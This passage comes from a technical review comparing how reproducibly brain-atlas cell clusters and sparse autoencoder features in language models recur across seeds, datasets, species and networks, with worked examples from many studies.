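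This is good evidence that the matches also hold for genes that weren't used to make them. The finest matches could still be wrong, because a gene that is active throughout one subclass and silent in another would correlate well even if the team had shuffled the partners within each subclass. Repeating the calculation after such a shuffle would show how much of the correlation depends on the exact pairs.

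#### Why the cerebellum does better than the hypothalamus

Cells in the cerebellum were much more likely to belong to reciprocal clusters than cells in the hypothalamus. In ten further mouse datasets that French and colleagues compared with the atlases, 71% of cells from the cerebellum and 21% of cells from the hypothalamus belonged to such clusters.

Much of the cerebellum's advantage comes from a few very large clusters. In the MERFISH data, 768,245 cells mapped to both sides of a reciprocal pair. One pair of granule cell clusters accounted for 151,723 of them, and a pair of cerebellar inhibitory neuron clusters for another 65,194. Together these two pairs make up 28% of the total.

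French and colleagues suggest that granule cells are easy to match because they express relatively few genes, which keeps the software from splitting them into many small clusters. Granule cells are also small, so a larger share of their RNA is in the nucleus, and measurements from whole cells and from nuclei should be more similar. The hypothalamus has much more varied cells, and the Allen team sampled it more heavily than the Broad team. Brain slices with more clusters generally had a smaller share of cells in reciprocal pairs (a correlation of −0.56). That share correlated more strongly (−0.71) with the difference between the numbers of Allen and Broad clusters in a slice, which suggests that uneven sampling and splitting also matter.

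Counting clusters instead of cells gives a somewhat different result. The Allen classes with more reciprocal clusters than expected include inhibitory and excitatory neurons of the midbrain and medulla, a part of the brainstem. A region can therefore have many recurring clusters even if its cells are not concentrated in one or two easily matched ones.

The ten further datasets were also used to test whether the reciprocal clusters appear elsewhere. On average, 74.3% of the clusters in each dataset were most similar to a reciprocal cluster in at least one atlas. If the best matches were random and independent, the share would be about 63% (1 − 0.62 × 0.60), because about 40% of the clusters in each atlas are reciprocal. The excess came mainly from the Broad atlas, where the odds of matching a reciprocal cluster were typically 1.9 times the expected odds, compared with 1.2 times for the Allen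 atlas.

### From one species to another

Researchers have also compared clusters across species, mostly with smaller taxonomies of a single brain region. Suresh, Crow and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative single-cell transcriptomic analysis of primate brains highlights human-specific regulatory evolution*, used 574,156 nuclei from the same part of the temporal cortex in humans, chimpanzees, gorillas, macaques and marmosets. The nuclei fall into 24 subclasses. Clustering each species separately gave between 103 clusters for marmosets and 151 for humans. These are the average best-vs-next scores:

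| Level | Within a species | Between species |
|---|---|---|
| Subclasses | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Clusters | 0.93 for neurons, 0.87 for other cells | 0.76 |

The drop from 0.93 to 0.76 reflects both finer division and a difference in how the subclasses and clusters were defined. Software had transferred all the subclass labels to each species from an earlier taxonomy of the human motor cortex, whereas the clusters came from five separate analyses. The high subclass score therefore shows that cells with the same label resemble each other across species, but not that five independent teams would have arrived at the same 24 subclasses.

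Many clusters had several similar counterparts in another species, so Suresh and colleagues combined them into larger groups. They joined clusters that were reciprocal best hits or had a best-vs-next score above 0.6 in at least one pair of species, then assigned the ambiguous ones according to their most similar neighbours. This sorted 594 clusters into 86 groups, 57 of which included all five species. Those 57 groups contain 492 of the original clusters (83%), but they average 1.7 clusters per species, so belonging to one doesn't mean that a cluster had a one-to-one match.

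To see what chance would produce, the team shuffled the cluster labels of the chimpanzee nuclei and matched the resulting clusters to the human ones. No match reached 0.6, and only one or two reached 0.51. The real matches are clearly better than random. A stricter control would shuffle labels only within each subclass, for the same reason as in the whole-brain comparison.

Surprisingly, clusters from different primates had a higher average score (0.76) than clusters from the two mouse atlases (about 0.6). Differences in resolution and method probably outweighed the difference in species. A single consortium produced all the primate data from nuclei and used the same clustering procedure. Each primate taxonomy had at most 151 clusters, while the mouse atlases had more than 5,000, including many that are very hard to tell apart. A cross-species score is therefore hard to interpret without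 knowing how finely the researchers divided the cells.

Bakken, Jorstad and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative cellular analysis of motor cortex in human, marmoset and mouse*, defined 24 types of inhibitory neuron and 13 types of excitatory neuron that all three species share. They divided the combined data very finely, then merged clusters until each contained nuclei from every species. This procedure guarantees that every type has a counterpart in each species, so the number of shared types does not measure replicability.

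The AUROCs are more informative. Distinctive inhibitory neurons, such as chandelier cells, averaged 0.99 within a species and 0.88 across species. Closely related subtypes averaged 0.84 within a species but only 0.50, no better than chance, across species. Bakken and colleagues could also align human and marmoset cell types at a finer level than they could align either species with mice.

French and colleagues extended their whole-brain comparison to 19 datasets from 16 other species, ranging from humans to spiders. The scores of the best matches fell steadily with evolutionary distance from the mouse (a correlation of −0.89). Of 1,192 clusters in these datasets, 215 had best matches to both members of the same reciprocal pair. After the team removed matches with inconsistent broad cell type labels, only 104 remained. Some of the original labels may have been wrong, but the loss of more than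 half the matches shows how easily a cluster can plausibly match clusters in both atlases without being the same kind of cell. The clusters that recurred in at least four species included microglia (the brain's immune cells), oligodendrocytes (which insulate nerve fibres) and chandelier cells.

Even subclasses don't always match well between species. Werner and colleagues found mouse counterparts for all nine primate subclasses of interneuron, using eight mouse datasets from 18 brain regions. The match for one subclass, Sncg, was weak, with scores only slightly higher than those of competing subclasses. The gene *SNCG*, after which the subclass is named, is a strong marker of it in mice, but in primates the gene is more active in a different branch of interneurons. Sets of ten or more marker genes were much more reliable than single genes, but the primate Sncg markers still did not identify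 a distinct group of mouse cells.

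## Dictionaries trained on other data or on another network

Two laboratories that map the same brain region work with different cells. The nearest equivalent for SAEs is training them on different activations, which researchers can get by feeding the same network different text or by using another network. Both changes usually reduce the overlap between dictionaries, but by how much depends heavily on the text and on how long the SAEs train.

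### New mice or a new brain region

Training two SAEs on different halves of a shuffled web crawl is like sequencing more mice with the same protocol, because the sentences differ but the mixture of topics is the same. Switching to a different web crawl is more like having a second laboratory dissect the same region, because the proportions change too, as they did between the two mouse atlases. Moving from web pages to children's stories or chat transcripts is like sampling another region. Nobody expects to find the granule cells of the cerebellum in a sample of cortex, so their absence there isn't a failure to replicate.

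Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) formalize this idea in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that a network builds its activations from a fixed set of "atomic" features, possibly far more than any SAE has. They prove that, under certain conditions, including a suitable sparsity setting, an SAE approximately recovers the atoms most prevalent in its training text, and that a larger dictionary recovers more of them. Two SAEs with four features each would therefore share only half their features if the four most prevalent atoms were 1, 2, 3 and 4 in one training text and 3, 4, 5 and 6 in the other. Both dictionaries would still describe the network correctly.

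The theory explains disagreement between seeds less well. Two SAEs trained on the same text should recover mostly the same atoms, so their differences would have to come from something else, such as poor training or an unsuitable sparsity setting.

*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* gives an example of sampling the wrong region. It studies the "refusal direction", a direction in a chat model's activations linked to refusing requests. An SAE trained on web text could not reconstruct this direction from a few interpretable features. A second SAE, trained on chat data from the same model, did better and yielded more useful features for steering refusals. Web text presumably contains few refusals, so the first SAE gained little in training from devoting features to them.

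### When the text matters more than the seed

*SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* compares the effects of text and seed on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. The TopK SAEs in this table have 12,288 features each, and a feature counts as matched if its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary is above a fixed cosine threshold:

| What differs | Matched features |
|---|---|
| Seed (both trained on TinyStories) | 56% |
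| Seed (both trained on OpenWebText) | 55% |
| Text: The Pile and RedPajama | 29% |
| Text: OpenWebText and RedPajama | 24% |
| Text: OpenWebText and TinyStories | 15% |
| Text: The Pile and TinyStories | 11% |
| Text: RedPajama and TinyStories | 6% |

TinyStories is a collection of simple, computer-generated children's stories, and the other three collections are largely web text. The three pairs that include TinyStories overlap least, as the comparison with brain regions would suggest. But even dictionaries trained on two broad collections share at most 29% of their features, about half the figure for a new seed. Changing the SAE design left 43% to 60% of features matched, and changing the number of active features left 33% to 56%.

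The study lists only one seed for the Pile and RedPajama SAEs, so the text comparisons apparently kept the starting weights the same. Changing the seed as well would probably lower the figures further. The results also come from a single layer of one small network, and nearest-neighbour matching slightly inflates them.

Peng and colleagues found more overlap in two large embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. SAEs trained on five different kinds of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features, depending on the pair. The team also ran principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the activations vary most. Most pairs of texts had none of these directions in common, and no pair shared more than 15%, so similar overall variation in the texts does not fully explain the overlap between dictionaries. The two studies used different networks and texts,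 which makes it hard to say why their results differ so much.

### Good scores with few shared features

Ghosh and colleagues, who trained SAEs on random fractions of a stream of activations, used three language models and four SAE designs. Their reference SAEs trained on all 500 million activations, which came from web text. This table shows the share of features with a counterpart in the reference SAE, under the strict rule that requires both encoder and decoder to match:

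| Network | SAE design | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | ReLU | 24% | 29% | 32% |
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Gemma-2-2B | ReLU | 28% | 41% | 47% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 2% | 17% | 29% |
| Qwen3-8B | ReLU | 19% | 25% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | BatchTopK | 1% | 9% | 18% |

These differences barely showed up in standard performance tests. One test replaces a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measures how much of the language model's predictive ability remains, on a scale where 1 means all of it. For Gemma's BatchTopK SAEs, the average gap between training on 5 million and 500 million activations was only 0.007. Other scores, such as how well a single feature identifies a given concept, rose and fell without a consistent trend, and the smaller runs sometimes did better. A researcher who relied on these tests could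 reasonably stop training at 5 million activations, when 98% of the dictionary's features fail the strict rule.

Ghosh and colleagues prove that the smaller and larger runs will approach the same features if four conditions hold. Both runs must have the same objective, and each must have enough data for its measured error to reflect the error on the whole stream. Training must also come close to the lowest possible error, and every dictionary that achieves this error must contain the same features. Good reconstruction is not evidence that the last condition holds, and more data can't make it hold. The disagreement between seeds suggests that at least one of the last two conditions often fails.

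Many features in the smaller runs had a recognisable counterpart. For Gemma's BatchTopK SAE with 5 million activations, the average decoder cosine was 0.454, whereas the earlier formula gives about 0.1 for random directions. Matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave the same partner for 67% of features. For Qwen's BatchTopK SAE with 50 million activations, lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 raised the shared proportion from 18% to 49%.

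Some of this similarity may come from the starting weights. In two of the team's three examples of matched features, the feature has the same position number in both dictionaries (2782 and 1507). Positions are arbitrary, so this would be extremely unlikely among 16,384 or more features unless the runs began with the same weights. One of these two pairs has an average cosine below 0.2. One feature in that pair responds to the word "average" and nearby statistical expressions, and the other responds to mathematical formatting and code. They may match only because they started with the same weights.

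Training length might also explain the low figures. Ghosh and colleagues state that they kept the number of training steps constant and used each activation only once. But with batches of 2,048, 5 million activations last about 2,400 steps and 500 million last about 244,000, so both statements can't be literally true. If the runs with fewer activations were shorter, the result may partly reflect the slow convergence that Liu found.

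A pair of reference SAEs trained with different seeds would be a useful addition. If these shared only 40% of their features, for example, a smaller run that matched 29% would be fairly close to the practical limit.

In a separate test, the team trained SAEs on activations chosen to be as far as possible from those already selected, much as neuroscientists sort samples to enrich for rare cells. These SAEs had more interpretable features in 79% of comparisons, but they reconstructed typical activations less well.

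### Text the network wrote itself

An SAE trained on text unfamiliar to the network might learn features of the text that have little to do with the network. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this by training SAEs on text that the network itself had generated from only a beginning-of-text marker. They measured how many features two SAEs shared when only the seed differed, so their figures show how the choice of text affects agreement between seeds, not how much dictionaries trained on different texts overlap.

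For Pythia 2.8B, the overlap was 29% with self-generated text, 23% with text from the smaller Pythia 1.4B, 22% with two collections of instructions and 13% with a third. For Pythia 1.4B, self-generated text and two of the instruction collections all gave about 71%. Self-generated text had no general advantage over web text. It gave the lowest overlap for four of five other networks, and for the fifth, GPT-2, its overlap fell between those of the two web collections. Cho and colleagues suggest that web text is varied enough to cover what these networks have learned. The generated texts may also lack variety, because their opening words covered only a small part of each network's vocabulary.

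Overlap differed much more between networks, at 52% to 54% for GPT-2 and 9% to 11% for Llama 3.1 8B. Paulo and Belrose found 30% for the related Llama 3 8B with a dictionary eight times as large, although larger dictionaries usually overlap less. Cho and colleagues trained their Llama 3.1 8B SAEs on only 150 million tokens, which may have been too few. Each of their percentages comes from a single pair of seeds, so small differences between texts mean little.

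### Matching features across networks

Researchers can't compare decoder vectors from different networks directly, but they can run both networks on the same text and look for features that are active on the same tokens. This is simplest when both networks divide text into tokens in the same way.

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared Pythia-160M with Mamba, a language model of similar size whose architecture has no attention heads. They trained SAEs on every layer of both and ran them on a million tokens. For each Pythia feature, they found the Mamba feature whose activations correlated most strongly with it. They repeated the search in a Pythia trained with another seed, and in a second set of SAEs trained on the original Pythia.

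| Where the search took place | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| New SAEs, same Pythia | 0.81 |
| Pythia trained with another seed | 0.76 |
| Mamba | 0.74 |

These changes are nested, since a new network also requires new SAEs. The average correlation is 0.26 below perfect for Mamba and 0.19 below when only the SAEs are new. On this measure, retraining the SAE accounts for almost three quarters of the shortfall, and changing the architecture adds little.

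However, the average may make the networks look more alike than they are. Each Pythia feature had almost 590,000 candidate matches in Mamba, twice as many as in another Pythia, and several Pythia features could be matched to the same Mamba feature. Over 30% of Pythia features had a correlation above 0.95 with their match, but those with correlations close to 1 were typically very simple and responded to single tokens, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending. More complex features mostly scored between 0.3 and 0.8. Their matches are more informative, because two networks trained on the same text can be expected to learn features for the same punctuation marks. Both networks were trained on the Pile, so this comparison changes the architecture but not the training data.

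### Similar spaces without matching features

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether features have similar relations to each other in different networks. For example, the features for "king" and "queen" might be close together in both networks even if each feature's direction in one network is unrelated to its direction in the other.

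The team first paired features by the correlation of their activations. They removed pairs that responded mainly to things like punctuation, pairs without a common word among their most activating tokens, and cases where several features had the same partner. This usually left about 20% of the pairs. They then put the decoder vectors of the remaining pairs into two tables, with one row per pair, and compared the tables with SVCCA, which reduces each table to its main axes, finds combinations of axes in one table that correlate with combinations in the other, and averages the correlations. A score of 1 means that a linear transformation, such as a rotation, can align the main axes of the two tables.

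Middle layers were the most similar. Layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B scored 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. A second measure, which correlates the distances between features in the two networks, was only 0.195, but still far above chance.

Two dictionaries can span similar spaces even when their individual features don't match. In a 16-dimensional space, one dictionary could consist of the 16 coordinate axes and another of 16 mutually perpendicular directions that are equally close to every axis. A rotation turns the first dictionary into the second, so they would get a perfect SVCCA score. But no feature in one would have a cosine above 1/√16, or 0.25, with any feature in the other. Gerasimov and colleagues report a related pattern within a single network, where unstable features can lie in reproducible subspaces.

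The scores also cover only the pairs that passed the filters, so they don't measure how many of the other 80% have counterparts. The evidence is better for the pairs that passed. In one comparison of two Pythia models, 24 pairs of emotion features scored 0.83. Shuffling the partners within this group lowered the score to 0.15, so sharing a category was not enough to produce the high score. In two Gemma models, however, 21 pairs of country features scored 0.39, which was not significantly above the shuffled average of 0.17.

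### Changing everything at once

Two laboratories would normally each choose their own seed, text, SAE design and training length. Very few studies have varied all four at once on the same network, and none seems to have reported what share of individual features recur.

Lan and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of training text when they compared their own SAEs for Pythia-70M with EleutherAI's. The two sets were trained on different text, but they also differed in passage length and number of active features, and EleutherAI used 8.2 billion tokens while the team used 100 million. The feature spaces were somewhat similar at layers 1, 3 and 5 but had almost nothing in common at layers 2 and 4. Only 4.6% of feature pairs passed the filters, but this isn't a replication rate, because the filters also discard good matches for punctuation. The team's own SAEs generally kept only 2%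 to 4% of pairs in other comparisons, so their short training alone may explain the low figure.

The GPT-2 study allows a rough estimate of how many features would still match if both the seed and the training data changed. A new seed left 55% of features matched, and a switch between two broad text collections left up to 29%. If the two effects were independent, changing both would leave about 0.55 × 0.29, or 16%. They probably aren't independent, because a feature that survives one change is likely to be common or easy to learn, and so may also survive the other. The true figure could therefore be closer to 29%, provided the SAE design and length of training stay the same.

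## Why some units find no partner

A cluster or feature can lack a counterpart for several reasons. It may be noise. The second dataset may lack the cells or text that produce it. The two analyses may describe the same thing at different levels of detail. Or the structure may be real but have no unique division into units, so each analysis divides it differently. Researchers can often tell these cases apart by collecting more data, merging neighbouring units or comparing groups of units instead of single ones.

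### Noise and missing samples

In cell data, the most obvious noise comes from damaged cells and from droplets that contain two cells. Random variation can also split a uniform group of cells. Such a split should not show up in genes that were not used for clustering, and it should move or disappear when researchers sequence more cells.

SAE features can lack a partner because they are noise, and dead features are the clearest case. A live feature could also be noise if its direction reflects the starting weights more than the network's activity. Removing such a feature should barely affect the reconstruction, and noise features from different runs should point in unrelated directions.

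A laboratory can easily overlook missing samples because it may not know which cells its protocol loses. *Comparative analysis of nuclei isolation methods for brain single-nucleus RNA sequencing* reports that different ways of extracting nuclei gave different mixtures of neurons. Two of the methods captured similar shares of one large group of excitatory neurons (59% and 57%), but one of them captured the smallest share of another group (about 18%).

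Incomplete cells are also hard to match. *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* matches neurons between wiring maps of two fly brains. In one map, some neurons have their branches cut off, so the researchers could not always rely on shape and also compared the neurons' connections.

Researchers can check whether the second sample lacked a cell type by comparing the unmatched cluster with that dataset's individual cells instead of its clusters. If no cells resemble the cluster, the sample probably lacked that type. If similar cells exist but sit inside a larger cluster, the two taxonomies differ in how finely they divide these cells.

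A similar check works for features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared two SAEs of GPT-2, with 768 and 1,536 features. The larger one has a feature for the phrase "make sure", and the closest features in the smaller one have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. The smaller SAE's reconstruction error was 2.70 on inputs where this feature was inactive and 3.29 where it was active. The larger SAE's error rose only from 2.23 to 2.52, so the smaller SAE seems to miss something that the feature represents. The same pattern held on average across the 657 features of the larger SAE that had no close match. Both SAEs were trained on the same text, so the smaller one missed these features because of its limited size.

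### Splitting and merging clusters

More data usually produce a more detailed taxonomy. In *Classes and continua of hippocampal CA1 inhibitory neurons revealed by single-cell transcriptomics*, Harris, Hochgerner and colleagues (2018) divided 3,663 inhibitory neurons from the mouse hippocampus into 49 clusters. When they reran the analysis on random subsets of the cells, the number of clusters grew roughly in proportion to the number of cells. It also grew with the number of RNA readings per cell. A laboratory that sampled the same types but half as many cells would therefore find fewer clusters, leaving many of the 49 without a one-to-one partner.

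The number of clusters also depends on the algorithm. Harris and colleagues applied theirs to data from the study that had found 23 interneuron subtypes in the visual cortex, and got 30 clusters. *Transcriptional and morphological profiling of parvalbumin interneuron subpopulations in the mouse hippocampus* lists other choices that can split or merge clusters, including how analysts estimate noise and which statistical criteria they use.

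In a nested tree, clusters without a one-to-one partner can still be matched at a higher level. Suppose one laboratory divides a subclass into three clusters and another divides it into five. At most three pairs can match one-to-one, but both laboratories can merge their clusters and recover the same subclass, because every cell in a cluster also belongs to the subclass above it. In the whole-mouse-brain taxonomy, one subclass of inhibitory neurons that express the gene *Sst* contains 73 clusters in 19 supertypes, according to *A brief history of somatostatin interneuron taxonomy*. Another laboratory might not reproduce the 73 clusters but still agree on the supertypes or the subclass.

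If merging neighbouring clusters produces many new matches, the original disagreement was about the level of detail. This test works only if both laboratories make the same broad divisions before the fine ones. French and colleagues gained only slightly more matches by merging clusters in the two whole-brain atlases, so different levels of detail probably explain only a small part of the disagreement between them.

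### Feature splitting and combination

Larger dictionaries split features as well. Leask and colleagues cite a feature that Bricken and colleagues found for base64, a way of writing computer data as text. In a larger SAE, it became three features, for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text.

Leask and colleagues inserted features from larger SAEs into smaller ones, a method they call stitching, to separate new features from finer versions of old ones. Features whose closest match in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity below 0.7 tended to improve the reconstruction, so they added information that the smaller SAE lacked. Features with closer matches tended to make it worse, because the stitched SAE then represented the same thing twice. Replacing the corresponding old features with these closer matches improved the reconstruction on average.

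Some features in the larger SAEs closely resembled several features in the smaller one, which suggests that each was a combination of those smaller-SAE features. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with images of circles, squares and triangles in red, green or blue. A small dictionary could have three colour features and three shape features, and describe a blue square with two of them. A dictionary with nine features could have one for each combination of colour and shape, and describe any image with a single feature. Sparsity therefore favours the combinations, even though they contain no new information.

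Combined features can easily fail to match. If "blue" and "square" have perpendicular directions of equal length, and the direction for "blue square" is their sum, it has a cosine of 1/√2, or 0.71, with each, just above the usual threshold of 0.7. If the sum also includes a perpendicular direction of the same length for size, the cosine falls to 1/√3, or 0.58, and the feature counts as unmatched. A cosine below 0.7 therefore doesn't prove that a feature is new.

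Leask and colleagues then trained a second SAE on the decoder vectors of an SAE with 49,152 features. This "meta-SAE" approximated each decoder vector using an average of four out of 2,304 more basic directions. A feature for Albert Einstein split into directions for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with E. Given descriptions of a feature's directions, a language model picked the right feature from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. However, the directions accounted for only 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors, so the original features are not just sums of these directions.

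Leask and colleagues call units canonical if they are unique, complete and indivisible. Their results suggest that SAEs of any size don't find such units, because small dictionaries miss some features and large ones contain combinations of features. The researchers are unsure whether canonical units exist, and recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task.

### Feature absorption

Sparsity can also leave gaps in what a feature responds to. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) examined an SAE of Gemma 2 2B with a feature that seems to respond to words starting with S. It doesn't respond to "short", which activates its own feature instead. The "short" feature includes some of the "starts with S" direction, so the SAE needs only one active feature instead of two. Chanin and colleagues call this "feature absorption".

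Removing the "short" feature strongly reduced the language model's ability to name the word's first letter, but removing only the part without the "starts with S" direction had no significant effect. This confirmed that the model used the "starts with S" direction within the "short" feature to name the letter.

A small simulation shows why training favours absorption. Chanin and colleagues generated activations from four perpendicular directions of length one. An SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When the second direction, c, occurred only together with the first, p, the SAE learned one feature for p that switched off whenever c was present, and another for p + c. When both are present, separate features for p and c would each have an activation of 1, for a total L1 penalty of 2. A single feature in the direction (p + c)/√2 gives an equally good reconstruction with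 an activation of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41.

If one SAE absorbed p and another didn't, their features for c would have a cosine of 0.71. The effect on the real "short" feature is much smaller. Its cosine with the "starts with S" direction is 0.12, so removing that direction would turn the feature by about 7 degrees. Absorption of this kind would rarely cause a mismatch between decoder vectors, but it could matter more when researchers match features by the inputs that activate them.

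Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones. Changing an SAE's size or sparsity did not eliminate it.

An SAE has no simple equivalent of moving up a tree, because a standard dictionary is a flat list that doesn't show which features belong together. A single tree would not be enough either, since "blue square" belongs with "blue circle" under colour and with "red square" under shape. Leask and colleagues grouped related features from two SAEs by linking all pairs whose cosine similarity was above a threshold. But these groups exist only for that pair of SAEs and change with the threshold, whereas every cell in a taxonomy has a subclass even if the taxonomy is never compared with another.

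### The same space with different directions

Two dictionaries can also disagree when they have the same size and level of detail. Suppose one SAE learns three features that point along the axes of a three-dimensional space, and another learns these:

u₁ = (2, 2, −1)/3, u₂ = (2, −1, 2)/3, u₃ = (−1, 2, 2)/3.

Each of these vectors has length one, and they are perpendicular to one another. Their cosines with the axes are:

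| | Axis 1 | Axis 2 | Axis 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 0.67 | 0.67 | −0.33 |
| u₂ | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0.67 |
| u₃ | −0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

No cosine exceeds 0.67, so at the usual threshold the two dictionaries share no features. But they span the same space. The first SAE can rebuild the activation (3, 1, 2) with strengths 3, 1 and 2, and the second can rebuild it as 2u₁ + 3u₂ + u₃. Both use three features and both sets of strengths add up to 6, so neither a limit on the number of active features nor an L1 penalty favours one dictionary over the other. The two totals are equal for every activation that both can rebuild.

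The second SAE cannot rebuild some inputs that the first can. For example, rebuilding (1, 0, 0) would require a strength of −1/3 for u₃, but activations cannot be negative. Training would therefore favour the first dictionary if the network often used one axis at a time. The choice between the dictionaries is arbitrary only if the three directions usually occur together in suitable proportions.

This kind of disagreement should look different from noise. Individual features would fail to recur, but the space they span would be the same in every run.

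### What 96 dictionaries have in common

Gerasimov and colleagues looked for this pattern in real SAEs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, using the same billion tokens in the same order and changing only the starting weights. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a feature whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. They divided this count by 95 to estimate the feature's reappearance probability.

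The study calls a feature stable if its estimate is at least 0.95, which requires a match in at least 91 of the other runs, and unstable if its estimate is at most 0.05, which allows no more than four matches. The average estimate was about 0.75. This is well above the 42% overlap that Paulo and Belrose found, but they used a different network, a larger dictionary and a stricter matching rule.

The team compared several SAE designs with 16,384 features each. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces:

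| SAE design | Active features | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 48 | 0.882 | 8.0% | 56.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
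| JumpReLU | 29 | 0.841 | 4.9% | 62.4% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work with several different numbers of active features. ReLU SAEs were again the most stable, though they reconstructed their inputs somewhat less accurately. But reconstruction quality doesn't fully determine stability. JumpReLU with 93 active features and TopK with 80 had the same explained variance, yet TopK had three times as many unstable features.

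The share of unstable features in TopK SAEs ranged from 0.5% in one layer of Gemma 2 2B to 47% in one layer of Pythia 160M. Quadrupling the number of features in the dictionary reduced the unstable share from 22% to 9% in layer 4 of GPT-2 but raised it from 6% to 47% in layer 7 of Pythia 160M.

In the main GPT-2 setting, the unstable share fell early in training and then levelled off at about 8%. After 10 billion tokens it remained at that level, though the stable share was still growing slowly.

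#### Are the unstable features noise?

Unstable features matter less to the network than stable ones. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable features. Gerasimov and colleagues more than made up for this difference by removing four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Removing the unstable features still did much less damage to the reconstruction, and less damage to GPT-2's predictions when the team put the altered reconstruction back into the network.

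Stable and unstable features also respond to different things. A language model's explanations of unstable features often mentioned fragments of words, such as "Tor" at the start of a word. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the explanations for unstable features and 11% of those for stable features, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of the explanations for unstable features and 32% of those for stable ones. GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart with 88% accuracy from the explanations alone.

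Unlike the evidence so far, the positions of the unstable features are not compatible with noise. Gerasimov and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise unstable features in one SAE from their decoder vectors alone, and it worked almost as well on SAEs from other seeds. The unstable features of different runs therefore occupy a similar part of the activation space, even though the individual vectors don't match.

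To compare these regions directly, the team found the main axes of the unstable features in one run and measured how much of another run's unstable features those axes captured. They captured nearly as much as the second run's own axes did. The shared region is still large. By a measure of effective dimension, the unstable features occupy about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for an equal number of stable features. Even a random 500-dimensional subspace would capture about 65% of a vector's squared length, so agreement on the first few axes is much better evidence of a shared region than agreement on all 500.

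#### A simulation with a known answer

Gerasimov and colleagues also built artificial data in 32 dimensions from 100 known features, of which 80 pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but features from the group of 20 reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25. The space covered by this group was still more similar between runs than chance would predict.

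The simulation shows that crowding many features into few dimensions can make them unstable. Its results fit less well with the idea that the features rotate within a plane. If each run learned 20 directions at random angles in that plane, nearly every direction would be within 46 degrees of one from any other run and would count as a match. The learned features therefore probably lie partly outside the plane.

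Most features failed to recur in control sparse autoencoders for an untrained GPT-2, yet automatic explanations of features could still score well. A plausible explanation therefore doesn't show that a feature is reproducible.

Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that the sizes of the stable and unstable groups depend on the cosine threshold and the 5% cut-off. They also say their results support one mechanism but do not prove that it produces every unstable feature in a real network.

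### Curved concepts

Concepts such as temperature, colour and the year vary continuously. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) show in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that Llama 3.1 8B represents several of them along curved lines or surfaces, which they call manifolds. For example, the activations for days of the week form a loop. When the researchers gradually moved an activation along one of these curves, the model's output also changed gradually, so the curves affect the model's behaviour.

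An SAE can represent a curve with a small, fixed group of features that span the space containing it. Bhalla and colleagues call this capture. The features can also tile the curve, each covering a short stretch. If many redundant features overlap at each point, the result is dilution.

The team tested five sparse autoencoder (SAE) designs and found mostly dilution, with many more features needed to rebuild a curve than the curve has dimensions. For calendar years, some features responded to the last digit and so became active every ten years, while others responded to the decade.

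Bhalla and colleagues suggest that SAEs trained from different seeds disagree partly because many different sets of features can cover a curve equally well. Suppose a concept forms a circle in a plane. One SAE covers it with features at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another with features at 60°, 180° and 300°. Both can rebuild every point from at most two features, but the closest features of the two SAEs are 60° apart, a cosine of 0.5, so none of them match.

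With four evenly spaced features in each SAE, each feature would be at most 45° from its closest match in the other SAE, so all would just pass the threshold of 0.7. Shifted tilings are therefore more likely to cause mismatches when few features cover a curve, or when the curve bends through many dimensions. The experiments on Llama varied the SAEs' design, size and sparsity but not the seed, so they don't show how much of the disagreement between seeds comes from curved concepts.

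A fairer comparison would first identify the features that represent a curve together, then match whole groups between runs. Cosine similarity is a poor way to find these groups, because features for distant parts of a curve may point in very different directions. In a small test with three concepts, Bhalla and colleagues got clearer groups by looking at which features tend to be active together or exclude each other.

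### Gradients between cell clusters

Some cell clusters are also pieces of a continuous gradient, in this case in gene expression. According to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, clustering algorithms were designed to find discrete patterns and tend to overlook subtler ones that vary over time or within a brain area.

Harris and colleagues tested whether neighbouring clusters of hippocampal cells are discrete. For each cell in a pair of clusters, they used all the genes to calculate how much better it fitted one cluster than the other. If the clusters are discrete, these scores should form two peaks. The team measured the separation with d′, which is roughly the distance between the centres of the two groups divided by their spread.

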